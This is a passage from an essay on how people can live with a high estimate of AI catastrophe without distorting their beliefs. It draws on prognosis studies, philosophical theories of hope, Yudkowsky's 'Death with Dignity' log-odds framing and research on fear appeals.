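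Researchers disagree about whether patients who understand their prognosis feel better or worse. In 2000 the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues reported that, among 200 people dying of cancer, those who didn't acknowledge their prognosis were nearly three times as likely to be clinically depressed as those who did. In 2017 Ryan Nipp and colleagues found the reverse among 350 Americans recently diagnosed with incurable cancer. Those who described themselves as terminally ill had a worse quality of life and were more anxious and depressed.

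Both findings could be correct. Chochinov's patients were closer to death and had probably had more time to get used to the idea. It's also hard to tell what caused what, because each study compared patients who were aware with patients who weren't. A depressed patient may avoid thinking about her prognosis. A very ill patient is more likely to know that she is dying, and also more likely to feel dreadful even if she doesn't know.

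In a study published in 2008, Alexi Wright and colleagues followed 332 patients with advanced cancer until they died. About a third had talked with their doctor about the care they wanted at the end of life. These patients were no more depressed or worried than the rest, and they had less aggressive treatment in their last week. The results count against the assumption that talking honestly about death usually leaves people in despair. They don't show that such conversations would be harmless for everyone, because doctors may have been readier to start them with people who seemed able to bear it.

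### Treating a fear that is partly right

Many therapies for anxiety encourage patients to notice that they have exaggerated a danger, which doesn't help much when the danger is real. After successful treatment for cancer, for example, people often fear that it will come back, and sometimes it does. *Conquer fear* (Butow, Bell and colleagues, 2013) mentions a study of men who had had testicular cancer about 11 years earlier. Although their risk of relapse was fairly low, the fear still bothered 24% of them "quite a bit" and another 7% "very much".

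Butow and colleagues designed a therapy, ConquerFear, to change how patients respond to thoughts of recurrence, without disputing that it could happen. It has five sessions of 60 to 90 minutes over ten weeks. Patients work out what they value and set goals that fit. They practise moving their attention when they start to brood, and noticing thoughts without judging or reacting to them. They also learn to put off worrying, and they question any belief that worrying is useful.

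In the fourth session, the therapist explains which symptoms might mean that the cancer has returned and how to tell them from harmless aches. Patient and therapist then agree how often she should examine herself and go for scans. Some patients check too often, and others are so afraid that they avoid the tests. Ruth could do almost the same by deciding to check AI forecasts every three months, say, and listing beforehand the kinds of news that would justify checking sooner.

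In *Randomized trial of ConquerFear* (2017), Butow, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 222 people to the therapy or to the same number of sessions of relaxation training. All had had a curable breast or bowel cancer or melanoma, and all had high levels of fear. Fear fell more in the ConquerFear group, and the difference was still there six months later. General anxiety also fell more at first, and distress about cancer stayed lower for the full six months.

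The other group also had a therapist's time and attention, so these can't explain the difference. The trial is good evidence that therapy can reduce fear of a real danger without telling patients that they are safe. It is weaker evidence that patients can become calmer while their estimate of the risk stays the same, because the researchers set out to measure fear, distress and quality of life, not whether patients judged their own risk correctly. Some may have become calmer because the fourth session taught them that most aches are harmless. That would also be a good result, but it would mean their fear fell because their estimate of the risk became more accurate.

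Their prognosis was also good, so Omar might wonder whether the method would work at 50%. Butow and colleagues describe an earlier German study of two kinds of group therapy, in which patients whose cancer had spread or returned gained the most. That study didn't assign patients at random, so it is only weak evidence that people in graver danger can benefit too.

### How far the comparison holds

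Most people at risk of Huntington's never take the test, and those who do probably expect to cope with the result. REVEAL's participants were also a selected group. Green and colleagues initially interviewed 301 people, but only 162 reached random assignment. They excluded anyone with high scores for anxiety or depression. The remaining participants were mostly women and had an average of about 17 years of education. They attended a 90-minute session on what the test could and couldn't show, and a counsellor interviewed them at once if their scores rose sharply.

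Someone who reads an alarming article about AI at midnight has none of the support that the patients had. If she has recently been seriously depressed, the count of severe reactions to Huntington's testing is more relevant to her than REVEAL's averages. She would do well to arrange some of that support, for example by reading when a friend is around.

The medical risks were also much better known. Researchers based the risk curves in REVEAL on families in which people had developed Alzheimer's, whereas Ruth's 20% rests on judgement. A carrier hears her result once and can begin to get used to it, but Ruth hears something new about AI every few weeks, and no test will ever give her a final answer. In that respect she is most like the 40 Canadians whose risk didn't change, the group that did worst. That would be a bad reason to talk herself into certainty, because the people with bad results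 had learned something and she would be making it up.

A patient's friends and doctors usually accept that her diagnosis is real. But the content writer's family thought her fear of AI was ridiculous, so she had to defend her fear as well as live with it.

Most importantly, a patient expects other people to outlive her, whereas an existential catastrophe could kill everyone. On Scheffler's account of why later generations matter to us, much of what she does therefore still has a point. She can write a will, record stories for her grandchildren or join a study that might help later patients. Huntington's disease weakens this contrast a little, because each of a carrier's children has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and some non-carriers start worrying instead about relatives who haven't taken the test. But a carrier can still expect most of the people she knows, and the world her children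 live in, to outlast her. None of the trials can show how people respond to accurate news that everyone may die together.

Ruth may have one advantage over the Huntington's carriers, who could do nothing to prevent their disease. CancerNetwork contrasts them with people who learn they carry a gene for bowel cancer. These people can be screened more often, and may worry less because they feel more in control. Ruth might get the same relief from work that made an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. For the people in Salamon's account, though, being able to help also made rest feel forbidden, a pressure Huntington's carriers don't face because resting doesn't affect whether they fall ill.

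## Hope, optimism and hopeful reframing

Two patients can want a cure equally and agree on its odds, yet differ in whether they hope for it. Martin (2013), in *How We Hope*, gives the example of Alan and Bess, two cancer patients in a trial of a drug that has about a 1% chance of curing them. That chance keeps Bess going but does little to sustain Alan.

The case is awkward for the standard account of hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes a typical version from the philosopher J. P. Day (1969), in which someone hopes for an outcome if and only if she wishes for it and gives it some probability, however small. Most versions also exclude outcomes she is certain of. Pettit points out in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004) that a fan watching a replay of a match he knows his team won can enjoy it but can't hope for the win.

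No probability is too small for hope, so even Bloom, who puts the chance of things going well at 3% or 5%, can hope. By the same reasoning, Alan hopes as much as Bess does.

Many philosophers think hope must involve more than the standard account allows, which is wanting an outcome and believing it is possible. Two people can want the same thing and agree on the odds, yet one hopes while the other despairs. The standard account also makes it hard to see why hope sustains some people when the odds are terrible, since wanting something improbable could just as easily make a person give up.

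### What the standard account leaves out

Luc Bovens thinks the missing part is imagination, an idea he first defended in *The value of hope* (1999). *Hope* (Bovens, 2021) gives the example of a Lana Del Rey fan who has never seen her perform. He would love her to play nearby and knows she might, but he rarely thinks about it. Bovens doesn't think the fan is hoping for a concert, because to hope for one he would have to spend some time picturing it, including what she might sing and who would come with him.

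This explains the difference between Ruth and someone who wants humanity to survive but never thinks about the year 2060. It explains despair less well, because a despairing person can also vividly picture what she longs for. Andrew Chignell, another philosopher, suggests that a hopeful person focuses on the outcome being possible, while a despairing person focuses on it being unlikely.

Bovens would probably call that the difference between hoping and being hopeful. He imagines that someone he loves is seriously ill. At first he assumes she will recover. When the test results get worse he can no longer assume this, but he still wants her to recover, thinks she might, and daydreams about how wonderful it would be. He is then hoping without being hopeful. Ruth may be in much the same state on her bad days.

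Philip Pettit compares hope with precaution. People renovating a house are often advised that, if they have agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder, they should plan everything else as if the work will cost $110,000. They don't have to believe the higher figure. They put their actual estimate "offline" and let the cautious one guide their decisions about furniture and fittings. In Pettit's view, hope works the same way for an outcome someone wants. A person hopes, in the full sense, when she acts as if the outcome will happen or has a good chance of happening, whatever she thinks the chance really is. This protects her from losing heart and keeps her steady when news raises or lowers her estimate.

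Martin objects that most hopeful people don't describe themselves this way. Bess accepts that her chance is 1% and doesn't act as if it were 50%. According to Martin, she differs from Alan in treating that 1% as permission to make plans, daydream about the cure and feel some excitement, and in treating her wish to be cured as a reason to do so.

Martin's theory also shows how hope can go wrong. A review of *How We Hope* explains that Bess's 1% estimate should be based on the evidence, while whether she should give herself permission to hope depends on her goals. She makes a mistake about medicine if she says 10% when the evidence supports 1%. But even with the right estimate, she may be hoping unwisely if she spends her savings on a holiday for the year after her cure.

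One complaint about Martin's account is that it makes hope too deliberate. People often have hopes they disapprove of. A man may hope that an estranged lover will come back without having given himself permission to hope, and while knowing that the hope does him no good and stops him meeting anyone else.

Each theory probably describes some hopes well. For the question of accuracy, it matters more that Bovens, Pettit and Martin all explain the difference between Alan and Bess by what the two imagine, assume or allow themselves, not by their estimates of the odds. If any of the three is right, Ruth could become much more hopeful tomorrow without believing anything new about AI.

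### Whether acting as if you will succeed distorts belief

Pettit's proposal looks the most dangerous for someone who wants to see clearly, because she would have to set her own estimate aside. He denies that this involves self-deception, because people can say openly that they are ignoring discouraging evidence for practical purposes, just as a homeowner can tell her friends that the builder is reliable and still budget for an overrun. Jackson (2021) calls the same attitude "accepting" a claim, which here means treating it as true when deciding what to do and is unrelated to accepting bad news.

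At any one moment, Pettit seems to be right. Omar can tell a colleague that a law he supports has a 10% chance of passing, then draft it as carefully as if it were certain to pass, without misleading the colleague or himself.

It is harder to keep this up as new evidence comes in. Pettit grants that a person who lives by such a hope may ask friends not to take him through the evidence, because he might lose the hope if they did. Pettit says, correctly, that this person isn't lying to himself, but earlier in the same essay he counts deciding not to look for disturbing evidence as a mild kind of self-deception. He could reply that Omar is protecting an assumption, not a belief, but Omar's belief needs the same evidence. If Omar avoids all news about the law from March to December, the 10% he reports in December will still be his estimate from March.

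Another difficulty is that people use their estimates to choose between projects. Suppose Omar can spend a year trying to pass one of two laws that would do equal good. He loves the one with a 10% chance of passing, but the duller one has a 25% chance. If he acts as if his favourite had a 50% chance, he will pick it and waste much of his year, even though he would give the right figures to anyone who asked.

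The advice to homeowners avoids this because it applies after they have chosen a builder. They compare the bids using their real estimates and only then start planning for $110,000. Omar could similarly use the true odds to choose the duller law, then work on it as if it will pass and set a date to reconsider the odds. On that date, he would need to drop the assumption that it will pass and return to his real estimate.

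Even with these precautions, hope may affect Omar's beliefs in ways he doesn't notice. Bovens, who is generally in favour of hope, thinks it makes wishful thinking harder to resist, and he suggests two reasons. People who picture something often enough may confuse what they have imagined with what they have reason to expect. They may also generalise from cases where hope helps. Someone who hopes to jump across a creek is more likely to make it, but hoping for good weather at a picnic doesn't change the weather. Omar's confidence might help him win over a legislator while making no difference to whether engineers can control a superintelligent machine. If he overlooks this difference, his success with legislators may make him calmer about the machine than he should be.

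### Radical hope, hopeful pessimism and existential hope

Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, has tried to describe hope for people who expect to lose nearly everything. He wrote about the Crow, a Native American people whose traditional way of life became impossible after the US government forced them onto reservations. They lost both the things they valued and the terms in which they understood a good life, so they couldn't say what it would now mean for things to go well. Lear calls the hope still open to them "radical hope", the hope that something good will emerge although nobody can yet say what.

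Radical hope might suit people who expect AI to leave them alive in a world where work, skill and achievement no longer mean what they did. It would even make some sense for survivors of a catastrophe who had lost control of their future. But it depends on someone being alive when a new kind of good life emerges, so it can't help a person who is thinking about extinction.

Mara van der Lugt's *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), which is mainly about climate change, distrusts the demand that campaigners be optimistic and argues that people can expect things to go badly without becoming resigned to it. The standard account of hope already allows someone to hope for what she thinks unlikely, and van der Lugt adds an ideal of how to live with that combination. A hopeful pessimist bases her commitment on the value of what she is trying to protect and on the future still being open. She doesn't look for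 reassurance about the odds, so she has no motive to lower her estimate of the danger. But if she became certain of disaster, she would no longer see the future as open.

"Existential hope" refers to a chance rather than an attitude. Owen Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term in a short 2015 paper as the counterpart of existential risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe. They define such a catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of the value we could expect from the future. Existential hope is the chance of the opposite, an event after which we can expect far more value than before. They call this event a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from J. R. R. Tolkien.

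Existential hope is therefore a probability, and it can be high whatever people feel. It can also be high at the same time as existential risk. Ruth might give a 20% chance to catastrophe, 30% to something wonderful and 50% to a future much like the present. If she then learned something that raised the chance of a wonderful future to 40% and lowered the chance of an ordinary one to 40%, her estimate of existential hope would rise while her estimate of existential risk stayed the same.

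### Three ways to make a grim belief bearable

Suppose Ruth has had a bad week and wants to feel better about her 20% estimate that things will go badly. She could raise her estimate that things will go well from 80% to, say, 90%. She could keep her estimate the same and think more about the good outcomes. Or she could start hoping for something else. Each is a kind of hopeful reframing, and each carries a different risk.

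#### Raising the estimate

Ruth may worry less because she gets good news, as some carriers in the REVEAL trial did when they learned their risk was lower than they had feared. That isn't reframing, but it would be a problem if she chose 90% because it is easier to live with.

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, defended a similar view in *The Will to Believe*, mainly to support religious faith. He asked what proof there was that being duped by hope was so much worse than being duped by fear. He thought people are entitled to believe something they can't prove if science can't settle the question, the belief could be true, and holding it makes them better off now. Ruth could claim to meet all three conditions.

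However, James was writing about a choice between believing and holding back. Ruth doesn't have to do either, because she can choose a probability that is as uncertain as the evidence requires. Her 20% already reflects that nobody can settle the question. If she lowers it to 10% for comfort, she will also halve the value she puts on a safeguard that would remove the risk, and most of the harm from her mistake will fall on other people.

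#### Attending to the good outcomes

One of Hutchinson's readers lectures on global catastrophes and has a two-year-old son. He thinks the risk to his son is unacceptably high, but he reminds himself that the boy is more likely than not to reach old age, and that the boy faced worse odds in intensive care as a newborn. If his figures are right, this reframing is accurate. Nobody can think about every possible future at once, and he has chosen to think about the larger share, in which his son grows old.

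Attention can still influence what people do. Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, argues that the hope of people who persevere involves a pattern of attention that inclines them towards risk. They care more than others about choosing something that might go very well, and less about choosing something that will very probably go fairly well. She draws on a version of decision theory in which a gamble between two outcomes is worth

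worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is a function that shows how much weight the person gives to that chance. If r(p) is simply p, this is the ordinary expected value.

Suppose that a research project has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does none, while a safer project will certainly do 30. The ordinary expected value of the risky project is 20, so the safer one looks better. But if a person's r(p) is the square root of p, she values the risky project at √0.2 × 100, or about 45, and chooses it. She still believes the chance is 20%, but she gives the good outcome more weight in her decision.

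This may be reasonable when she is choosing her own career. It is much more worrying when the head of an AI company dwells on cured diseases while deciding whether to release a dangerous model. He could estimate the same chance of catastrophe as his critics and still take a risk with their lives that they would refuse.

#### Changing what one hopes for

The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel described an invalid who hopes to be well by a certain date. If he is still ill then, he may despair. He is in a better position if he can see that not everything is lost even without a cure. For Marcel this kind of hope depended on God, but people do something similar without religion. Bovens imagines a journalist who longs for a Pulitzer Prize, asks herself why, and realises that she wants recognition because she wants a worthwhile career. She may then decide that useful work would make her career worthwhile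 without the prize.

Omar's new hope might be that he and his daughter have a good summer, or that his briefings give a few more people a chance to prevent the catastrophe. Neither hope requires him to change his 50% estimate. Moellendorf points out in *Hope and Reasons* that a hope can be at fault if what is hoped for isn't really possible, but a good summer is clearly possible.

The risk here is that Omar's values may change, because someone who can't get what he wants may persuade himself that he never wanted it much. If Omar hopes for a good summer and would still be overjoyed to learn that his daughter will live to be ninety, he has added a hope without caring less about her future. If he would feel little at the news, he has stopped caring about something that matters, and he would no longer count as accepting the danger in the demanding sense.

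### "We will win" and "You will be OK"

Real examples are often harder to classify. Hutchinson has a friend with very short timelines and a high expectation of doom who stays calm by deliberately adopting the frame of "we will win". Taken literally, this is a prediction that contradicts what the friend believes. But she still reports a high chance of doom, so she doesn't seem to have raised her estimate of success. She sounds more like Pettit's hopeful person, who works as if she will succeed but would admit, if asked, that she probably won't.

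We can't tell from one sentence whether the frame has affected her judgement. It would help to know whether her estimate still gets worse when the news does, and whether she has planned for losing. A general who tells his troops that they will win can still prepare a retreat. But if she has stopped following bad news, or refuses to discuss what to do if her project fails, the frame has begun to affect her judgement. Either way, her calm partly depends on the frame, so she isn't an example of someone who stays calm without consolation.

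The post *You will be OK* combines a prediction with advice about how to live. Boaz Barak, who works on the alignment team at OpenAI and is a professor of computer science at Harvard, wrote it because he was worried about young people who were frightened of AI. Several readers told him that he couldn't honestly make the promise in the title, and one suggested "act like you will be OK" instead. On 1 January 2026 he added an explanation that he considered a vast improvement in most people's lives the most likely outcome, though he didn't mean that every reader would be fine or that catastrophe was impossible. He also said that people should live from day to day on the hypothesis that they will be OK, even though they might not be.

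Barak's prediction is a claim about the world. A reader can reasonably become more optimistic after weighing his reasons, but if she accepts the prediction because the title is soothing, she is raising her estimate to comfort herself. One commenter suspected that AI companies attract and keep unusually optimistic people. That is a reason to give the prediction less weight, but it isn't much of an objection to Barak's advice.

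The advice is to focus on the part of the future that people can influence. If the chance of doom is X and a person can't change it, Barak says, she should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. For some decisions this is exactly right. Suppose that an option a is worth V(a) to her if things go well, and that catastrophe would leave her with c whatever she chose. The option's expected value is

(1 − X) × V(a) + X × c

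Since X and c are the same for every option, the best option is the one with the highest V(a). A student choosing between nursing and engineering can therefore often ignore the risk and make the same choice she would have made by considering it, and she will probably worry less.

The shortcut fails if the options would leave her with different amounts even in a catastrophe. A year of travelling now is worth something whether or not the world ends in 2035, whereas long training is useful only if it doesn't. The shortcut also fails if her choice would change X. Barak recognises this and works on reducing the risk himself. He compares other dangers to traffic accidents, where people should wear a seatbelt and then stop thinking about the danger. A commenter objected that people rightly guard against outcomes well under 50% likely, for example by not smoking, and Barak replied that this was more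 or less his point about seatbelts.

So his working hypothesis is a sound default, provided people drop it for decisions that the risk should affect. The longer title he considered would have made the hypothesis clearer by saying that readers would most likely be OK and should spend most of their time acting on that assumption.

### The child who might live for a thousand years

Once, when Hutchinson was struggling with the thought that her son might not grow up, a friend told her that AI will increase his expected lifespan, because he could live so much longer if things go well. She gives no figures for this claim, but she found it surprisingly reassuring.

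Suppose that without AI the child would live another 70 years. With AI, there are three possibilities:

| What happens | Chance | Further years of life | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an early catastrophe | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| He lives an ordinary lifespan | 75% | 70 | 52.5 |
| AI leads to a cure for ageing | 5% | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Average | | | 103.5 |

On these figures the friend is right. The average is 103.5 years, which is 33.5 more than the child would have without AI.

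But all of the gain comes from the 5%. If those children lived only 70 years like most of the others, the average would be 57 years, and AI would have shortened the child's life in expectation. The chance of an early death has much less effect on the average. If it rose from 20% to 71%, with fewer children living ordinary lifespans, the average would still be just over 70 years, so a child's life expectancy would have gone up even though he would probably be dead in five years.

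The average is also very sensitive to the chance of a cure for ageing, which nobody knows. Moving one percentage point from the ordinary lifespan to the thousand-year one adds 9.3 years to the average, so a parent who wanted comfort could get plenty of it, perhaps without noticing, by putting the chance of a cure at 7% instead of 5%.

Nor is it obvious that an average is the right thing to care about. It treats the step from 930 years to 1,000 as worth the same as the first 70. Suppose instead that every doubling of a life is equally valuable, so that going from 5 years to 10 matters as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same as a certain life of L years, where

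ln L = 0.2 ln 5 + 0.75 ln 70 + 0.05 ln 1,000 ≈ 3.85

This makes L about 47 years, much worse than the 70 he would have had without AI. Many parents would probably agree, and would refuse a pill with these odds if a doctor offered it to their healthy child.

The same prospect can make the danger feel worse. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom writes that until recently he thought he and the people he loves might live for millennia, and that his 2015 wedding speech mentioned a time when lovers never need to die. He says this makes the disappointment all the more crushing. If Hutchinson's son died early, he would lose 65 years of an ordinary lifespan, but 995 years if he would otherwise have lived for a thousand. Hutchinson takes comfort in the same possible future because she focuses on the chance of getting it, while Bloom thinks about the chance of losing it.

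Hutchinson's comfort comes from thinking about the good outcomes without changing her estimate of how likely they are. This is legitimate, because an honest picture includes the 5%, which someone who thinks only about the catastrophe leaves out. But it gives her no reason to think her son is safer. His chance of dying within five years is still 20%, as it was before her friend spoke.

### Which reframings an accurate person can use

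Ruth can check any comforting thought by writing down her estimate before she turns to it and again when she feels better. If the second estimate is more optimistic and she can't name anything she has learned, the comfort has made her less accurate. Hutchinson says that she sometimes feels at peace about the future, as if things were bound to turn out well, although she has no evidence for this. This is harmless as long as she doesn't report the feeling as a forecast.

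Paying attention to the good outcomes passes this check, and so does changing what one hopes for. Acting as if success were likely can also pass, if Ruth chooses her projects based on the real odds and keeps reading the news. Raising one's estimate of success for comfort is the only one of the four that always fails.

But an unchanged estimate isn't quite enough, because Ruth also has to use it. Bovens recommends hope partly because it helps people accept good gambles. He describes a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down a single coin-toss bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would take it a hundred times. Over a hundred tosses he would almost certainly make money. Bovens thinks hope can give people the courage to take such bets one at a time, since life will offer them many more.

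That is good advice for someone nervous about changing jobs, but it doesn't apply to a gamble with human extinction, because nobody would be left to try again if we lost. Ruth can focus on the 80% when she plans her holidays, but she also has to consider the 20% when she decides whether to support a law that would slow AI down.

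## Whether people need hope to work on the risk

Hope may make Ruth happier, but it is less clear that she would do more about AI if she had more of it. A common argument implies that she couldn't do anything at all without it:

1. People work against a danger only if they think that their work could help.
2. To think that your work could help is to hope.
3. So people work against a danger only if they hope.

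Suppose that Lena, who researches AI safety, thinks humanity has a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If she needs hope to keep working, and 5% doesn't give her enough, she has a motive to persuade herself that the chance is higher.

The first step is roughly right, though it has exceptions. Most of the Jewish fighters who rose against the Germans in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943 did not expect to win or survive. They fought partly to choose how they died. People seem to need to think that an action will achieve something, though not necessarily victory.

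The second step depends on what "hope" means. On the standard account, Lena hopes for survival when she puts its chance at 5%, and would still hope for it at 0.5%, as long as she wants it. The conclusion is then true, but she already has the hope she needs and has no reason to adjust her estimate. If hope also requires her to picture success, as Bovens thinks, or to act as if success were likely, as Pettit thinks, the second step is false. A doctor can give antibiotics to a man who will probably die, because they improve his chances, without picturing him at home with his family. If "hope" means optimism, the second step isn't even plausible.

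So the argument is convincing only if "hope" changes its meaning halfway through. People do usually need efficacy, the belief that an action is available and would make a difference.

### What one percentage point is worth

Lena's chance of success and the difference she makes are separate quantities. Suppose that her project would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 6%, and that a more cheerful colleague's project would raise it from what he thinks is 60% to 61%. If survival is worth V more than catastrophe, the two projects are worth

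(0.06 − 0.05) × V = (0.61 − 0.60) × V = 0.01 × V

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, each project saves 80 million lives in expectation.

Lena's project may still feel more futile than the colleague's, even though each would make the difference in only one of a hundred possible futures. On the colleague's figures, humanity survives in 60 of the others and is lost in 39, whatever he does. On Lena's, it survives in 5 and is lost in 94, whatever she does. The colleague will therefore be alive in most of the futures his project doesn't affect, where he can believe that it helped.

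Optimism without efficacy is also possible. Someone who is sure that engineers will make AI safe without his help is very optimistic about the future but has no reason to work on the risk.

A person's work usually raises the chance of survival by far less than a percentage point, so it is hard to feel that the work helps even when it does. If Lena's whole career raised that chance by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but neither she nor anyone else could detect the change.

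### Death with Dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that his institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not survive AI. He saw that people lose heart when even doubling the chance of survival would only take it from roughly 0% to roughly 0%. So he suggested a different goal, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would.

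Yudkowsky had said basically everything in the post on other days, according to Jeffrey Ladish in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, but the post's date gave readers an excuse to treat it as a joke.

Dignity sounds like a matter of bearing, but Yudkowsky gave it a unit of measurement. If the chance of survival is p, the odds of survival are p/(1 − p), and their logarithm to base 2 gives the log-odds in bits:

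log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Humanity gains one bit of dignity each time someone doubles its odds of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% slightly more than doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98, and gains about 1.01 bits. Raising it from 50% to 51% gains only about 0.06 bits, though both changes add one percentage point and save the same number of lives in expectation.

Since the lives are equal, it may seem perverse to score the first step so much higher. The reason lies in how hard a point is to get. Suppose that making AI safe takes research of a certain quality, and nobody knows exactly how good it has to be. Let q be the quality that researchers reach, t the best guess at the quality they need, and s a measure of how uncertain that guess is. If the uncertainty has a particular S-shape, called a logistic curve, then

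log₂(p / (1 − p)) = (q − t) / s

Every unit of progress in q then adds 1/s bits, however far away the target is. What it adds in percentage points depends heavily on the starting position. The last column of the table takes the advance that would turn 50% into 51% and applies it elsewhere:

| Chance of survival at the start | Bits gained by adding one percentage point | Percentage points gained from the same research advance |
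|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.63 |

This complicates the claim that optimism doesn't matter. A percentage point is worth the same whatever the starting probability, but on this model Lena has to work about five times as hard to gain one as someone who starts at 50%. Her pessimism lowers her efficacy, and at 1% she would have to work about 25 times as hard. Complacency has the same effect, since the advance adds only 0.19 points at 95%, the same as at 5%. The people with most reason to work are those who think the outcome could easily go either way, which includes Omar and, to a lesser degree, Ruth.

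Yudkowsky's own effort followed this curve. He says he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and that he borrowed against his future and partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. At a 1% chance of survival, the advance in the table would still save about three million lives in expectation, so extreme pessimism weakens the case for working but comes nowhere near removing it. The real curve may not have this shape.

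#### The case for counting in bits

Counting bits lets a pessimist see progress. If Lena cares only about whether humanity survives, every day of her career will probably look like part of a failure, but counting bits allows her to have a good month. In the terms used for hopeful reframing, she has changed what she hopes for without changing her estimate of humanity's chances.

Measuring progress in bits also lets people who disagree about the danger agree about how much progress has been made. Suppose a breakthrough cuts Ruth's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%. Her odds of survival go from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain of about 1.2 bits. For somebody who puts the risk at 99%, the same gain lowers it only to about 98%. If they compare the drops in percentage points, ten for Ruth and about one for the other person, they seem to disagree about the research, when they disagree only about how high the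 risk was before the breakthrough.

Yudkowsky likes the goal mainly because it gives nobody a reason to pretend. He especially criticises people who say their plan must work because otherwise everyone is dead anyway, and who then act as if it will. He thinks someone who makes one comfortable assumption soon makes more. If Lena makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, she is planning for a situation that has a 0.8% chance of being real. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because of some surprise that nobody can now name, and that the people able to use it will be those who kept track of their real situation. Pettit's hopeful person runs some risk of losing track, because she may mean to set her estimate aside only while she works, but could easily forget how many estimates she has set aside.

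Dignity in this sense doesn't mean resignation. Yudkowsky calls it ridiculous to suggest that people should stop regretting their deaths or stop fighting, because doing so wouldn't raise the odds of survival. For the same reason, he wouldn't lie to people to keep their spirits up.

#### Objections

Ladish accepts the strategy but dislikes the name "dying with dignity", which makes him think of a terminally ill patient who is peaceful and no longer trying to live. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can try to limit the damage, which usually just means losing more slowly, or she can work out which cards would still let her win (her "outs") and play as if one of them might come. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish says that thinking about a wonderful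 future helps him get up in the morning, and that people can have hope even when the odds are long.

He admits that his phrase carries the risk Yudkowsky warned about, because a player can get attached to one unlikely card. He answers by distinguishing comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right in any successful plan. Suppose survival requires four independent things, each with a 30% chance. All four will happen about 0.8% of the time. If Lena raises one of them to 60%, she doubles the total to 1.6%, even though the other three remain unlikely and outside her control. She has picked a part of the problem that every solution includes, without assuming that the other parts will go right.

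Readers reacted to Yudkowsky's post in opposite ways. It brought one to tears. Another said its goal amounted to giving up, and a third decided to start working on AI safety because it was now obvious to them that no expert had the problem under control. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, which appeared within about two weeks, advised people to work out for themselves how to live with a high estimate of the risk, provided that their method kept them in touch with reality. That advice is sensible but limited, and it reflects how little anyone knew about which framing works for which people.

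A more technical objection is that bits are a poor measure of what matters. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, depending on a fact Lena could look up, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Her overall chance is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits. If she looks up the fact, she will end at −9.96 or −6.63 bits, an average of −8.30. So she should expect to lose 0.8 bits by finding out, even though finding out doesn't make survival less likely and might help her choose a better plan. Anyone who took the score literally would have a motive to stay ignorant, which Yudkowsky does not want.

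Lena can avoid the problem by using bits as a rough measure of a month's work and probabilities for real decisions. When she knows what each option would do to the chance of survival, the two measures always rank the options in the same order. When the results are uncertain, the rankings can differ, and she should go by the probability.

The score also can't replace efficacy, the belief that one's actions can make a difference. If Lena became convinced that nothing she did could affect the odds, her work would score zero bits, and she would do better to spend the time with people she loves.

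### The case against hope

Some environmental campaigners think hope gets in the way of action. In his 2006 essay *Beyond Hope*, the American writer Derrick Jensen defined hope as a longing for a future condition over which you have no agency. He wrote that he hopes the next plane he boards won't crash, since he can do nothing about that. But he doesn't hope that he will eat tomorrow, because he will just do it. Likewise, he doesn't hope that the coho salmon will survive, because he intends to do whatever it takes to keep people from wiping them out.

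Jensen's definition reverses the second step of the argument. If hope is only for what we can't influence, a person who thinks her work could help isn't hoping. This is partly a dispute about a word, since most people would say that a surgeon hopes her operation will succeed. But Jensen also claims that people who hope are often waiting for somebody else to act. Ruth, for example, might ignore a petition because she hopes the AI companies will solve the problem among themselves.

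The Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg went further at Davos in January 2019, when she told an audience of business and political leaders that she didn't want their hope. She said, "I want you to panic," and then told them to act as if their house were on fire.

But as Salamon's second principle for emergencies suggests, it matters whether frightened people know what to do. Someone who has just learned about AI risk may not know, unlike people in a burning house. Whether alarm leads her to act may depend on what she thinks she can do, and psychologists have run many experiments on roughly that question.

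### Experiments with alarming messages

Most of these experiments concern health. Researchers show one group a frightening message, for example about tetanus or skin cancer, and another group a milder message or none, then compare what the two groups think, intend or do. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 such papers, covering 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who had seen the scarier message would score higher than someone who hadn't about 58 times in 100.

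So fear does persuade people a little. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, points out that the experiments compared people who saw more frightening material with people who saw less frightening material, and didn't necessarily compare people who were afraid with people who weren't. She also advised against using fear alone, because teaching people the skills they need will usually work better.

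The messages had a larger effect, 0.43 on average, when they included a statement about efficacy. "Efficacy" covers two beliefs. *Response efficacy* is the belief that an action works, for instance that the vaccine prevents tetanus. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that you can do it, for instance that you can get to the clinic. Leading theories of fear appeals held that a message needs both, or frightened people will try to get rid of their fear and ignore the danger.

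Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, looking only at intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages worked better if they told people the recommended action was effective. Telling people they could take that action made no detectable difference.

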